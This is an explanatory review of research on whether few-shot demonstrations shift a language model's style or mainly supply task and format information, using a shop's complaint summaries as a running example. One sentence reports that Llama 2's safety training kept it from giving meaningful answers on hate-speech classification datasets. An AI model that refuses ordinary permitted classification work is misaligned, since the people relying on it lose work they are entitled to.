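# Do Few-Shot Examples Change a Language Model's Style, and How to Separate That Effect from Task Information

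## Demonstrations, style and task information

A large language model generates text that continues a prompt. Some prompts contain only an instruction. Others add a few worked examples of the task, and the model then often answers in a noticeably different style, which may be shorter or longer, more or less formal, or with or without headings. The style of the examples may cause this difference, but so may other things the examples provide, such as information about the task, and researchers have found these effects hard to separate.

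Most of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, usually an input with its output. Zero-shot prompting uses an instruction and no demonstrations, while few-shot prompting uses a small number of them. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, about as many as GPT-3 could process at once, but *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) reports few-shot prompts with up to 300. Any change in behaviour that demonstrations cause is called in-context learning. Unlike training, it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns something new from demonstrations or only recognises a pattern from its training.

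GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Such a model gives a usable answer when the prompt contains only an instruction. Its default style is the style of its answers when the prompt contains neither demonstrations nor an instruction about style.

### A complaint email, with and without demonstrations

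Suppose a shop that sells household appliances wants short summaries of the complaints it receives. In one email a customer reports that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. She has written to the support desk twice and heard nothing, and she wants her money back, not another kettle. Given the zero-shot prompt "Summarise this complaint email", an instruction-tuned model might return something like this:

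> The customer is writing to express dissatisfaction with a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. She contacted support twice without receiving a response and is requesting a full refund rather than a replacement.

Now the shop inserts three older emails into the prompt, each with the summary that its staff wrote at the time.

| Older email, in outline | Staff summary |
|---|---|
| A toaster, bought as a wedding present, never switched on; the customer would like one that works | Toaster dead on arrival. Wants replacement. |
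| A blender came nine days late, and the courier left it with a neighbour; the customer had paid extra for fast delivery | Blender nine days late. Wants delivery fee back. |
| The shop took payment for an iron twice, and the customer's bank has been no help | Double charge for iron. Wants money back. |

With these in the prompt, the same model might return: "Kettle lid cracked. Wants refund."

The style has changed. The new summary has no articles, its second sentence has no subject, and the polite filler is gone. The demonstrations also narrowed the task. Every staff summary gives only the problem and the remedy and leaves out the rest (the wedding, the neighbour, the bank), so the new kettle summary omits the two unanswered emails. The word "summarise" had not specified which details to keep. Brown and colleagues give a similar example, a request to "make a table of world records for the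 200m dash", which specifies neither the table's layout nor what belongs in it.

The demonstrations also fixed a format of two short sentences with no introduction, made the prompt several times longer, and introduced topics and vocabulary, which a model can copy too literally. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) describes a language model used to set how much data a computer may send into a network at one time. With one example in the prompt, the model tended to give values close to those in the example instead of working out new ones from the current state of the network, and it performed worse than with no example.

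So it is not obvious that the style of the terse demonstrations made the kettle summary terse. A model that had picked up only the task and format ("problem, then remedy, in two sentences") could have written "The kettle has a cracked lid. The customer would like a refund," which doesn't match the demonstrations' style.

### Where the borders blur

Style here means the choices about how something is said that leave its content the same. *Does It Capture STEL?* (Wegmann and Nguyen, 2021), a test for methods that measure style, uses the same broad contrast between how something is said and what is said. Its sentence pairs keep the meaning and vary the wording, as in "Are you one of their fans?" and "r u a fan of them or something?", or "it has" and "it's". Code also has style, since two programs can do exactly the same thing with different variable names, indentation and comments.

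Content is what is said. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview of research on rewriting text in another style, defines it as "the subject matter, theme, or topics the author writes about". For a summary, content must also include the facts. Style transfer research often defines style by whatever labels a dataset has, and some datasets label sentiment. By the definition above, sentiment is not style, since turning a glowing review into a hostile one changes what the reviewer said.

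Format is the layout and permitted shape of an answer, such as a one-word label or a JSON object (a standard way of writing data as named fields). Task information is anything in the prompt that bears on whether an answer is correct or suitable. In the complaint prompt, this includes the word "summarise" and the fact that all three staff summaries name a remedy.

These definitions work for most prompts, but not all. Suppose the shop wants to sort its complaints instead of summarising them, and each demonstration ends in one word: "delivery", "billing" or "fault". That word is both format and task, because nothing else in the prompt gives the shop's categories. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) treats the set of possible labels and the pairing of inputs with labels as separate aspects of demonstrations. An experimenter can vary the two separately, though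 either could reasonably go under "format" or "task".

When a prompt asks a model to write like a particular author, the style is the task, so a demonstration of that style supplies task information. The two effects can be separated only if the task is defined apart from the style, for example by the facts that the text must convey. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) also point out in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* that a person tends to write about certain topics, so a measure trained to recognise authors may partly be recognising topics.

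*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of that problem. In the study, models imitated some 400 ordinary writers. As a baseline, four of the models also wrote news articles from a content summary alone, with no sample of the journalist's work. A program trained to identify authors still placed the right journalist among its top five candidates, out of 50, for 84 to 88 per cent of these articles. Wang and colleagues attributed this largely to overlap in topic.

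*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) concludes that it may be impossible to separate style from content completely, since some aspects of writing belong to both. People speak more formally in a job interview than in a bar, to use Wegmann and Nguyen's example, and they also talk about different things. An experiment needs only enough separation that leftover differences in content cannot account for the result.

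### Imitation on request and without one

Models follow the style of a prompt's demonstrations both when the prompt contains an instruction to do so (requested imitation) and when it doesn't (unrequested imitation).

The few-shot prompt that Wang and colleagues used explicitly asks the model to analyse the author's style, tone and voice and to write something that "closely mimics" them. Their zero-shot prompt mentions neither an author nor a style. The two prompts therefore differ in their instructions as well as their demonstrations, and either or both could cause a gain in resemblance. This doesn't affect their main question, which was how close models can get to a person's style, but the effect of the writing samples alone cannot be determined from their figures.

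Some of the evidence that models imitate style without being asked comes from conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) gave sixteen models the opening turns of existing dialogues and asked only for a continuation. The replies generally resembled the preceding turn more than randomly drawn utterances did, in features such as length and word choice. The earlier turns are text in the prompt with its own style, though they aren't strictly demonstrations because nobody included them as examples of a task. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to the complaint email. They reworded the reference answers in demonstrations for summarising and story writing, gave no instruction about style, and concluded from the resulting drop in scores that the models had followed the new wording.

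The complaint prompt is of the unrequested kind. The shop never said "be as curt as our staff".

### Showing that a prompt matters, and showing which property matters

The claim that demonstrations causally shift a model's style means that different demonstrations, with all else the same, would have led to a different distribution of outputs. The claim concerns a distribution because most systems choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt yields different texts on different runs. It also fits a familiar philosophical account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) describes this account as treating causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", and a prompt is very easy to manipulate.

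A researcher can run the same language model on the same kettle email with and without the three demonstrations, then compare the outputs. In most sciences, researchers can observe only one side of such a comparison. For example, nobody can observe both what a person earns after college and what the same person would have earned without it. With a language model, the researcher also decides which prompt goes with which email, so the emails cannot explain a systematic difference in the outputs. It is therefore easy to show that prompts change outputs, and few people doubt it.

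When few-shot examples change a model's output, it is hard to tell which property of the prompt caused the change. Social scientists have had the same problem in experiments where people read texts. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of respondents who read a candidate's biography and then rate the candidate. The experimenter can randomise who reads which biography, but she wants to know the effect of one feature, such as military service. If a biography that mentions service also mentions a dishonourable discharge, the ratings will reflect both. The paper contrasts the aim of isolating one feature with the A/B tests common in industry, which compare blocks of text without trying to explain why one does better. A plain comparison of zero-shot and few-shot outputs is an A/B test in this sense.

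*The Confounder Trap* (2026) states the distinction more exactly. It separates the effect of changing one property of a text while the others stay fixed from the effect of assigning a text that carries a certain label, since texts with that label may also differ in other ways. Suppose the shop has two clerks and takes its demonstrations first from one and then from the other. Each clerk is a source, meaning the author, model or corpus that a set of demonstrations comes from. If the model's summaries are terser with the first clerk's demonstrations, the choice of clerk had an effect. This doesn't show that the clerk's *style* had an effect, because the first clerk may deal only with broken goods, or may habitually leave out what the customer has already tried.

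The zero-shot contrast is the style score of few-shot outputs minus that of zero-shot outputs. It includes every effect of the demonstrations, not only that of their style. The source contrast is the difference in style score between outputs prompted with demonstrations from two sources, with the number, content and format of the demonstrations matched. It is much closer to the effect of style, but how close depends on the matching, so an exact definition of the effect must specify what has to match.

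It is hard to match demonstrations on everything except style. *LittleLearner* (2026) includes a careful attempt, with sets of worked maths problems that share the same questions but present the reasoning in different styles, including bare equations and full sentences. The prose solutions average 374 characters and the equations 99, so length changed along with style. Only the prose set raised the chat-tuned model's accuracy above its zero-shot level, and the comparison does not show whether the sentences or the extra text caused the gain. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, where they alter one feature inside a model as it writes. They warn that such an intervention is rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb other features that tend to occur with the target.

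### What depends on the answer

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in the transcript of a real flight, with and without the complete transcript of a different flight as a demonstration. The demonstration made the models' replies more similar to the human controller's. But the models reproduced the form of controller speech far more reliably than its operational content, so an evaluator who looked only at similarity to the human transcript could easily mistake an improvement in radio style for an improvement in traffic control.

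In personalised writing, a user might give the model a folder of old emails as examples. These may convey the user's voice, or mostly the user's usual subjects, in which case a short description of those subjects would work as well.

Demonstrations can also confound comparisons between models. Blevins and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally converge less on the style of a conversation than base models do. If two models receive the same demonstrations and their outputs differ in style, the models may have different default styles, or they may imitate the demonstrations to different degrees. If the outputs are similar in style, the demonstrations may be hiding a difference that a zero-shot prompt would reveal.

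Researchers hold three main views of what demonstrations do, and each suggests a different explanation for the summary "Kettle lid cracked. Wants refund." The first is that demonstrations mainly convey form. Min and colleagues found that replacing correct labels with random ones barely lowered accuracy, and on this view the summary is curt because the examples were curt. The second is that demonstrations mainly identify the task, as Xie, Liang and colleagues propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) restates. On this view, the model has inferred what kind of document it is completing, perhaps a help-desk log, and writes in the usual style of such logs. The third is that demonstrations only partly shift a model's default style, which seems to fit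 Wang and colleagues' results. If so, a real model's summary of the kettle email would probably be a little longer and more polite than anything the shop's staff would write.

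## The view that demonstrations mainly pass on form

Suppose someone shuffles the shop's three staff summaries, so that the email about the late blender is paired with "Toaster dead on arrival. Wants replacement." If demonstrations mainly pass on form, this mistake should do little harm. An instruction-tuned model can already summarise a complaint, so the demonstrations only have to show what this shop's summaries look like, and the shuffled ones do that as well as the correct ones.

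The evidence for this view begins with labels, because it is easy to make a label wrong without changing anything else in the prompt.

### Demonstrations with random labels

Min and colleagues used 26 datasets in which a model picks its answer from a few options, for example whether a sentence of financial news is positive, negative or neutral. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and normally put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They determined each model's answer in two ways. The direct method takes the label most probable given the input, and the channel method takes the label that makes the input most probable.

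One demonstration in the financial dataset pairs "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price" with the label "neutral". Min and colleagues distinguished four properties of such demonstrations and removed them in turn.

| Property | How they removed it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input-label mapping: each input has its correct label | Drew labels at random from the permitted ones, so "neutral" might become "negative" | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
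| Input distribution: the inputs resemble the test input | Kept the random labels, but replaced the sentences with others from an unrelated news collection | A further 3 to 16 points lower, with one exception |
| Label space: the labels are the permitted ones | Kept the original sentences, but used random English words such as "wave" as labels | 5 to 16 points lower than with random permitted labels (direct method), 0 to 2 points (channel method) |
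| Format: a label follows each input | Left out all the labels, or all the inputs | About as low as with no demonstrations, or lower |

Random labels lowered performance by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. In three of four cases, these demonstrations kept 92 to 100 per cent of the improvement over zero-shot prompting. In the fourth, accuracy fell by nearly 10 points.

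Much of the benefit of demonstrations came from their layout. One set paired unrelated news sentences with randomly chosen permitted labels, so the list of labels was the only correct information about the task. With this set, a version of GPT-2 further trained to use demonstrations kept 95 per cent of the usual gain in classification and 82 per cent in multiple choice. It did significantly worse when the researchers deleted the news sentences and left only the labels.

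Min and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned during training how inputs relate to labels, for instance that a glowing review goes with the word "positive". Demonstrations helped the models use this knowledge, which would also fit the view that demonstrations mainly identify the task.

Some results differ greatly from the averages. On the financial dataset, for example, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. The scoring method also compared only the permitted labels, so no model could give an answer in the wrong form. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations with wrong labels can still improve the choice among permitted labels, but not how often demonstrations turn an unusable answer into a usable one.

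### Dividing the accuracy gain into three parts

A model that writes freely often gives unusable answers. Suppose the shop sorts its complaints with a script that searches the model's answers for "delivery", "billing" or "fault". The script marks "customer service" wrong because it isn't one of the shop's categories. It also marks "shipping trouble" wrong, even though that means delivery, because the answer doesn't contain the word "delivery".

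Long and colleagues therefore sorted answers into three groups: those outside the label space, those inside it but in an unrecognised format, and those with a recognised label. Only a recognised label can count as correct. They compared each answer given without demonstrations to the answer given with them, and divided the change in accuracy over N test inputs into three parts:

- Label space: (a − b) / N, where a is the number of answers that move from outside the label space to the correct label, and b is the number of correct answers that move outside it.
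- Label format: (c − d) / N, where c is the number of answers that move from an unrecognised format to the correct label, and d is the number of correct answers that move to an unrecognised format.
- Discrimination: (e − f) / N, where e is the number of recognised answers that change from wrong to right, and f is the number that change from right to wrong.

Suppose the shop has 100 complaints and the model sorts 50 of them correctly without demonstrations. With demonstrations, 13 answers that were outside the label space become correct, and 1 correct answer moves outside it. Another 8 answers change from an unrecognised format to the correct label, and none changes the other way. Among the answers that the script recognised both times, 6 change from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. Label space therefore contributes (13 − 1) / 100, or 12 percentage points, label format contributes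 8, and discrimination contributes 1. Accuracy rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and 20 of the 21 points gained come from the form of the answers.

The real results were similar. Long and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models five randomly chosen demonstrations on nine classification datasets. The table shows the average contribution of each part, in percentage points. Llama 2's averages cover only seven datasets, because its safety training kept it from giving meaningful answers about hate speech.

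| Model | Label space | Label format | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Discrimination was close to zero because the demonstrations made almost as many answers wrong as they corrected. Among ChatGPT's recognised answers, 13 per cent changed from wrong to right and 10 per cent from right to wrong.

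Some of these averages depend heavily on a single dataset. On TREC, where the task is to identify the type of answer a question calls for, only 9 per cent of Mistral's zero-shot answers contained a recognised label. Demonstrations fixed this, and label space contributed 57 points. Without TREC, Mistral's average for label space would be under 3 points.

The published figures are also inconsistent, because the three parts do not add up to the whole gain, as they should by construction. On MRPC, a dataset of possible paraphrases, demonstrations raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 36 points. But 88 per cent of its zero-shot answers already had a recognised label, so better form could have added at most 12 points. Discrimination must account for at least 24 points, but Long and colleagues report 9.5. Over all nine datasets, about 4 points of ChatGPT's gain are unexplained. Even if all 4 belong to discrimination,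 form still accounts for most of the gain.

The method may also overstate the role of form. When the model's answer changes from "customer service" to "delivery", and "delivery" is right, the method attributes the whole gain to label space. But the model also had to pick the right category out of three, and the demonstrations may have helped it do so.

### Wrong labels and a written list of labels

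Long and colleagues also replaced every label in the demonstrations with a wrong one. The models still produced recognised labels, as expected if demonstrations mainly teach the form of an answer. Correct demonstrations changed 18.7 per cent of ChatGPT's answers from unusable to recognised, and wrong ones changed 18.3 per cent. The share fell from 15.4 to 14.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and from 13.8 to 11.2 per cent for Mistral, and it hardly changed for Llama 2. These results suggest that wrong labels often do little damage because they mainly harm discrimination, which contributed little even when the labels were correct. Mistral is a partial exception, since wrong labels cut its total accuracy gain from 8.9 points to 3.9.

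If demonstrations work by showing which answers are allowed, listing those answers should work too. Long and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that listed the allowed labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Basic instruction | Labels listed | Demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
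| Mistral 7B Instruct | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

For the two OpenAI models, one extra sentence listing the labels did as much as five demonstrations, and adding the demonstrations as well changed accuracy by less than a point. The demonstrations still added 3 points for Mistral and nearly 12 for Llama 2. Llama 2 followed the list less reliably, giving a recognised label in 87 per cent of its answers with the list and 97 per cent with demonstrations. Even the Llama 2 result fits the view fairly well, because the demonstrations helped most where the list had failed to fix the form.

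### Base models that answer like assistants

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues extended the argument from labels to full prose answers. To see what instruction tuning changes, they first had a tuned model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). At each position, they gave the base version of the model the query and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

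For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the tuned version's top token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. In each of three pairs of models, the base and tuned versions clearly disagreed at only about 5 to 8 per cent of positions. Many of the tokens at those positions were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" or the "Remember" that introduces a closing summary. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model an assistant's style, and that the knowledge comes from the original training.

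These percentages probably overstate how similar the two models are. The base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" largely sets the style. The models did disagree most at the start of answers. Some of the shifted tokens, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", are also not stylistic, because they often determine whether the user gets an answer.

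If a polite opening is enough to make a base model continue like an assistant, a few examples might be too. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt called URIAL, which contains a system prompt (general instructions to the assistant) and three fixed examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. In one example, about renewable energy, the assistant greets the user and then gives a numbered list, with a topic and details for each item. In another, it politely refuses to help the user torture a friend who stole some money, and suggests talking to someone instead.

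GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated answers to 1,000 instructions from existing datasets, from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base model Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with no examples, 3.18 with plainly written ones and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the tuned version's 4.47. With URIAL, two stronger base models scored higher than their tuned versions, Mistral 7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama 2 70B by 4.74 to 4.67.

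The rise from 3.18 to 4.33 may not be due to style alone. URIAL also adds the system prompt, and its example answers are more detailed than the plain ones. Llama 2's own answers grew from an average of 87 words to 200, so the higher ratings may partly reflect content.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Leaving out the system prompt's rules made little difference, so the examples matter more than the rules. But the tuned models usually scored higher than the base models with URIAL, and by a wide margin when the base model was strong. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.99. Mistral 7B scored 6.6 on the first turn with no examples when it used Lin and colleagues' settings for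 choosing each next token, and URIAL raised this only to 7.0.

### From labels to prose

Much of this evidence concerns the choice of a label, and a one-word label has hardly any style. Min and colleagues never varied style, and none of their tasks involved writing, although Lin and colleagues cite them as observing that in-context learning is highly sensitive to the style of demonstrations. Min and colleagues explained that their test is hard to extend to free text because it needs outputs that are wrong for the input but otherwise typical of correct ones. Long and colleagues restyled some demonstrations for summaries and stories, but they broke down the gain only for classification and for tasks that label words or phrases within a sentence.

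Zhao and colleagues came closer to running the missing test by changing how questions and answers were paired in URIAL's three examples. The table shows first-turn scores on MT-Bench.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Questions with one another's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
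| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Three sample answers without their questions worked almost as well as complete demonstrations, which supports the form view. The swapped answers count against it, because they are the same three texts in the same style, yet both models did worse with them than with no examples. For open-ended tasks, then, it does matter whether outputs fit their inputs.

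Random answers did less harm when they came from the same category as the question, such as when a question about code was paired with the answer to a different question about code. Zhao and colleagues took this as evidence that a suitable style is crucial. Content could also explain the result, because answers from another category are further off topic.

So the shop's shuffled summaries might do more damage than the form view predicts. A model could learn from them that a summary need not match its email. It might still write curtly, but a quality score such as MT-Bench's would not measure that curtness, because an answer can match the examples' style perfectly and still be useless.

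The result about written instructions may not carry over to prose either. One sentence can list every permitted label, but a complete description of the staff's style would have to mention the missing articles, the missing subjects, the two-sentence limit and whatever else a reader picks up from the examples without being able to name it. Demonstrations may therefore add more to an instruction about style than to a list of labels.

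### Results on newer models

Min, Long, Lin and their colleagues studied models released between 2019 and 2023. Later work confirms that demonstrations convey form, but finds that correct labels matter more than those studies suggested.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take audio input. Shuffling the demonstrations' labels did not affect how often the models answered in the required format, and the study concludes that the models used demonstrations mostly to identify the possible labels and the format. Demonstrations do not always control format, though. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), instruction-tuned models had to answer multiple-choice questions using a given label style, such as numbers, letters or Roman numerals. Three demonstrations raised the share of acceptable labels only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

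Wrong labels can greatly reduce accuracy if they are all the same. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that six models' accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less when all eight demonstrations had the same misleading label, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Qwen3-8B was right 42 per cent of the time when seven of the eight labels were misleading, but never when all eight were. These results refute the claim that labels don't matter, but they fit Min and colleagues' finding about label space, because demonstrations with a single label suggest that only one answer is possible.

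*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the form view. Eight correct demonstrations raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over eight tasks from 69.5 to 79.3 per cent. The study excluded every answer that matched no label, so this gain cannot come only from making more answers usable. Demonstrations with systematically inverted labels beat zero-shot prompting on only one task. On that task, correct labels raised accuracy from a very low 40.6 per cent to 78.4, and inverted labels raised it to 71.6.

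The similarity between the demonstrations and the test input seems to matter a good deal. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models classify political texts, using the most similar training examples as demonstrations. On reports of political violence, these raised Mistral 7B's F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, from 0.55 to 0.77. Random demonstrations lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. When the researchers kept the similar examples but switched their labels, the models' predictions moved towards the new labels. Long and colleagues had also found that similar examples improve discrimination. Their finding that discrimination contributes almost nothing therefore applies to demonstrations chosen at random, and many practical systems don't choose them that way.

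The clearest confirmation comes from mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied demonstrations that show each step of the reasoning. The prompt asked for the result inside a special box command, but a common scoring script took the last number in the answer instead, so it marked many correct zero-shot answers wrong. With this script, demonstrations helped even when "xxx" replaced their questions and reasoning, leaving only the closing phrase "So the answer is". With the corrected script, strong models such as Qwen2.5 72B generally did as well or better without demonstrations. Some weaker or older models, including Llama 2 7B, still gained from them.

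Cheng and colleagues measured whether the models' answers were right, but not how the models wrote out their reasoning. They noticed that Ministral 8B could pick up overly simple reasoning from the demonstrations, which made the demonstrations less useful. In that model, at least, the demonstrations seem to have changed how it reasoned without making its reasoning more accurate.

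## The view that demonstrations mainly identify the task

On the second view, the kettle summary is curt because the model has inferred that the text is something like a help-desk log. The staff's wording matters only as one clue to the kind of document, along with subject matter and layout.

### Inferring the kind of document

Xie and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically. They assume that each document in the training data has a latent concept, a hidden property that governs how its text continues. Short biographies on Wikipedia, for example, typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To continue such a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although ordinary biographies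 don't switch from one person to the next like this.

The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over concepts. Xie and colleagues write an integral instead, which also covers concepts that vary continuously. By Bayes' rule, p(concept | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept), where p(concept) is the prior, the concept's probability before the model sees the prompt. Each demonstration adds evidence, so with enough demonstrations one concept usually gets most of the weight in the average.

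Suppose a model has to write a short note about a kettle, and the note can only be an informal forum post or a formal report. The prior probability of a forum post is 10 per cent. Each demonstration is three times as likely to appear in a forum post as in a report. Where "it's" and "it is" would both fit, forum posts use "it's" 80 per cent of the time and reports use it 10 per cent of the time.

The odds of a forum post start at 1 to 9. One demonstration triples them to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 per cent. The probability of a contraction is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 27.5 per cent.

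| Demonstrations | Probability of "informal forum post" (per cent) | Probability of a contraction (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17 |
| 1 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 |
| 3 | 75 | 62.5 |

Under this calculation, demonstrations can make contractions more common without containing any. They might suggest a forum through slang, or through requests to other kettle owners for advice. If demonstrations mainly conveyed form, the model would pick up only the features of style they contain. An experimenter could therefore test between the two views by removing every contraction from a set of informal demonstrations and checking whether contractions still become more common in the model's outputs.

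### Tests of the Bayesian account

Xie and colleagues tested their theory by training small models on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language, in which each document followed one of five concepts. The models' accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with the length of each example. The theory predicts the effect of length because the inputs, as well as the outputs, carry evidence about the concept. The models failed to learn from examples when all the training text followed a single concept, or when the prompt followed a concept that was not in the training text.

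The artificial words have no style, so these results support the mechanism but don't show that it governs style. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied a similar idea to authors. He generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles by three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes both, even where they contradict each other. He then trained a small network on the articles without labelling who wrote them. A simple classifier could still identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89 per cent of the time.

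These authors differ in their beliefs, but the argument should also apply to style, since the style of a text's opening helps predict the rest. Andreas cautions that real models infer such traits much less cleanly.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests the Bayesian account on instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers asked each model whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as, for example, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They modelled the log odds that the model adopts the persona as

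log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is how quickly further examples lose force. In the forum example, b is log(1/9), γ is log 3 and α is zero. If α were 0.5 instead, three demonstrations would raise the probability of a forum post only to 43 per cent, and the two kinds of document would become equally likely at the fourth demonstration instead of the second.

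The models' answers followed the S-shaped curve that this formula predicts, changing little at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. The formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities. (The full formula has another term for experiments that also altered the models' internal activations.) But the researchers fitted the formula's parameters to the models' behaviour, and other processes can produce S-shaped curves. The high correlation is therefore stronger evidence that the change follows this curve than that Bayesian inference causes it. The models also answered only "Yes" or "No", so their answers show a change of persona but not of style.

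Newer work suggests that inference over familiar concepts is only part of the explanation. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on artificial tasks and found two processes in the same model. For tasks from its training, a model weighted the known possibilities roughly according to Bayes' rule. For new tasks, it could often use statistics of the prompt directly, but only if it had been trained on enough different tasks.

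### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, had drawn a similar distinction for ordinary language tasks. In task recognition, a model uses the demonstrations' inputs and labels to identify the task, but relies on its training for how inputs and labels go together. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels from the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues separated the two by changing the labels:

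- Correct labels allow both recognition and learning.
- Random labels, drawn from the permitted ones as in Min and colleagues' experiment, allow only recognition, because the pairing contains no information.
- Abstract labels, such as "0" and "1", allow only learning. The researchers removed all wording that could reveal the task and reassigned the symbols at random for each prompt, so "0" could mean "negative" in one prompt and "positive" in the next.

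They tested three families of base models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. With random labels, average accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models improved steadily with more of them.

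The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model at detecting hateful tweets illustrates the pattern, in per cent.

| Labels | 8 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| Abstract | 55 | 60 | 64 |
| Correct | 59 | 64 | 66 |

The smallest GPT-3 model stayed between 48 and 54 per cent in all nine cases. (The published results repeat the same runs of figures under several datasets, apparently through a copying error, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for any one dataset.)

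By analogy, if the model only needs to recognize a style, a few demonstrations should produce most of the change. It would have to learn a style it has rarely seen, such as a shop's private shorthand, so its imitation should improve with more demonstrations and be better in larger models. Applying the experiment's results to style is an extrapolation, because every answer in it was a single token.

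However, a slow change would not prove that a model is learning a new style. The personas in *Belief Dynamics* were presumably familiar from training, but some took dozens of examples to emerge because their prior probability was low. An informal style might emerge slowly in an instruction-tuned model for the same reason. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a large model might solve the abstract tasks by matching them to patterns from its training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

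### Variable names that carry task information

If a model infers the task from everything in a demonstration, changing the demonstration's style may also remove information about the task. This happens in code, where variable names are a matter of style, but a name like `total_price` also indicates what the code is for.

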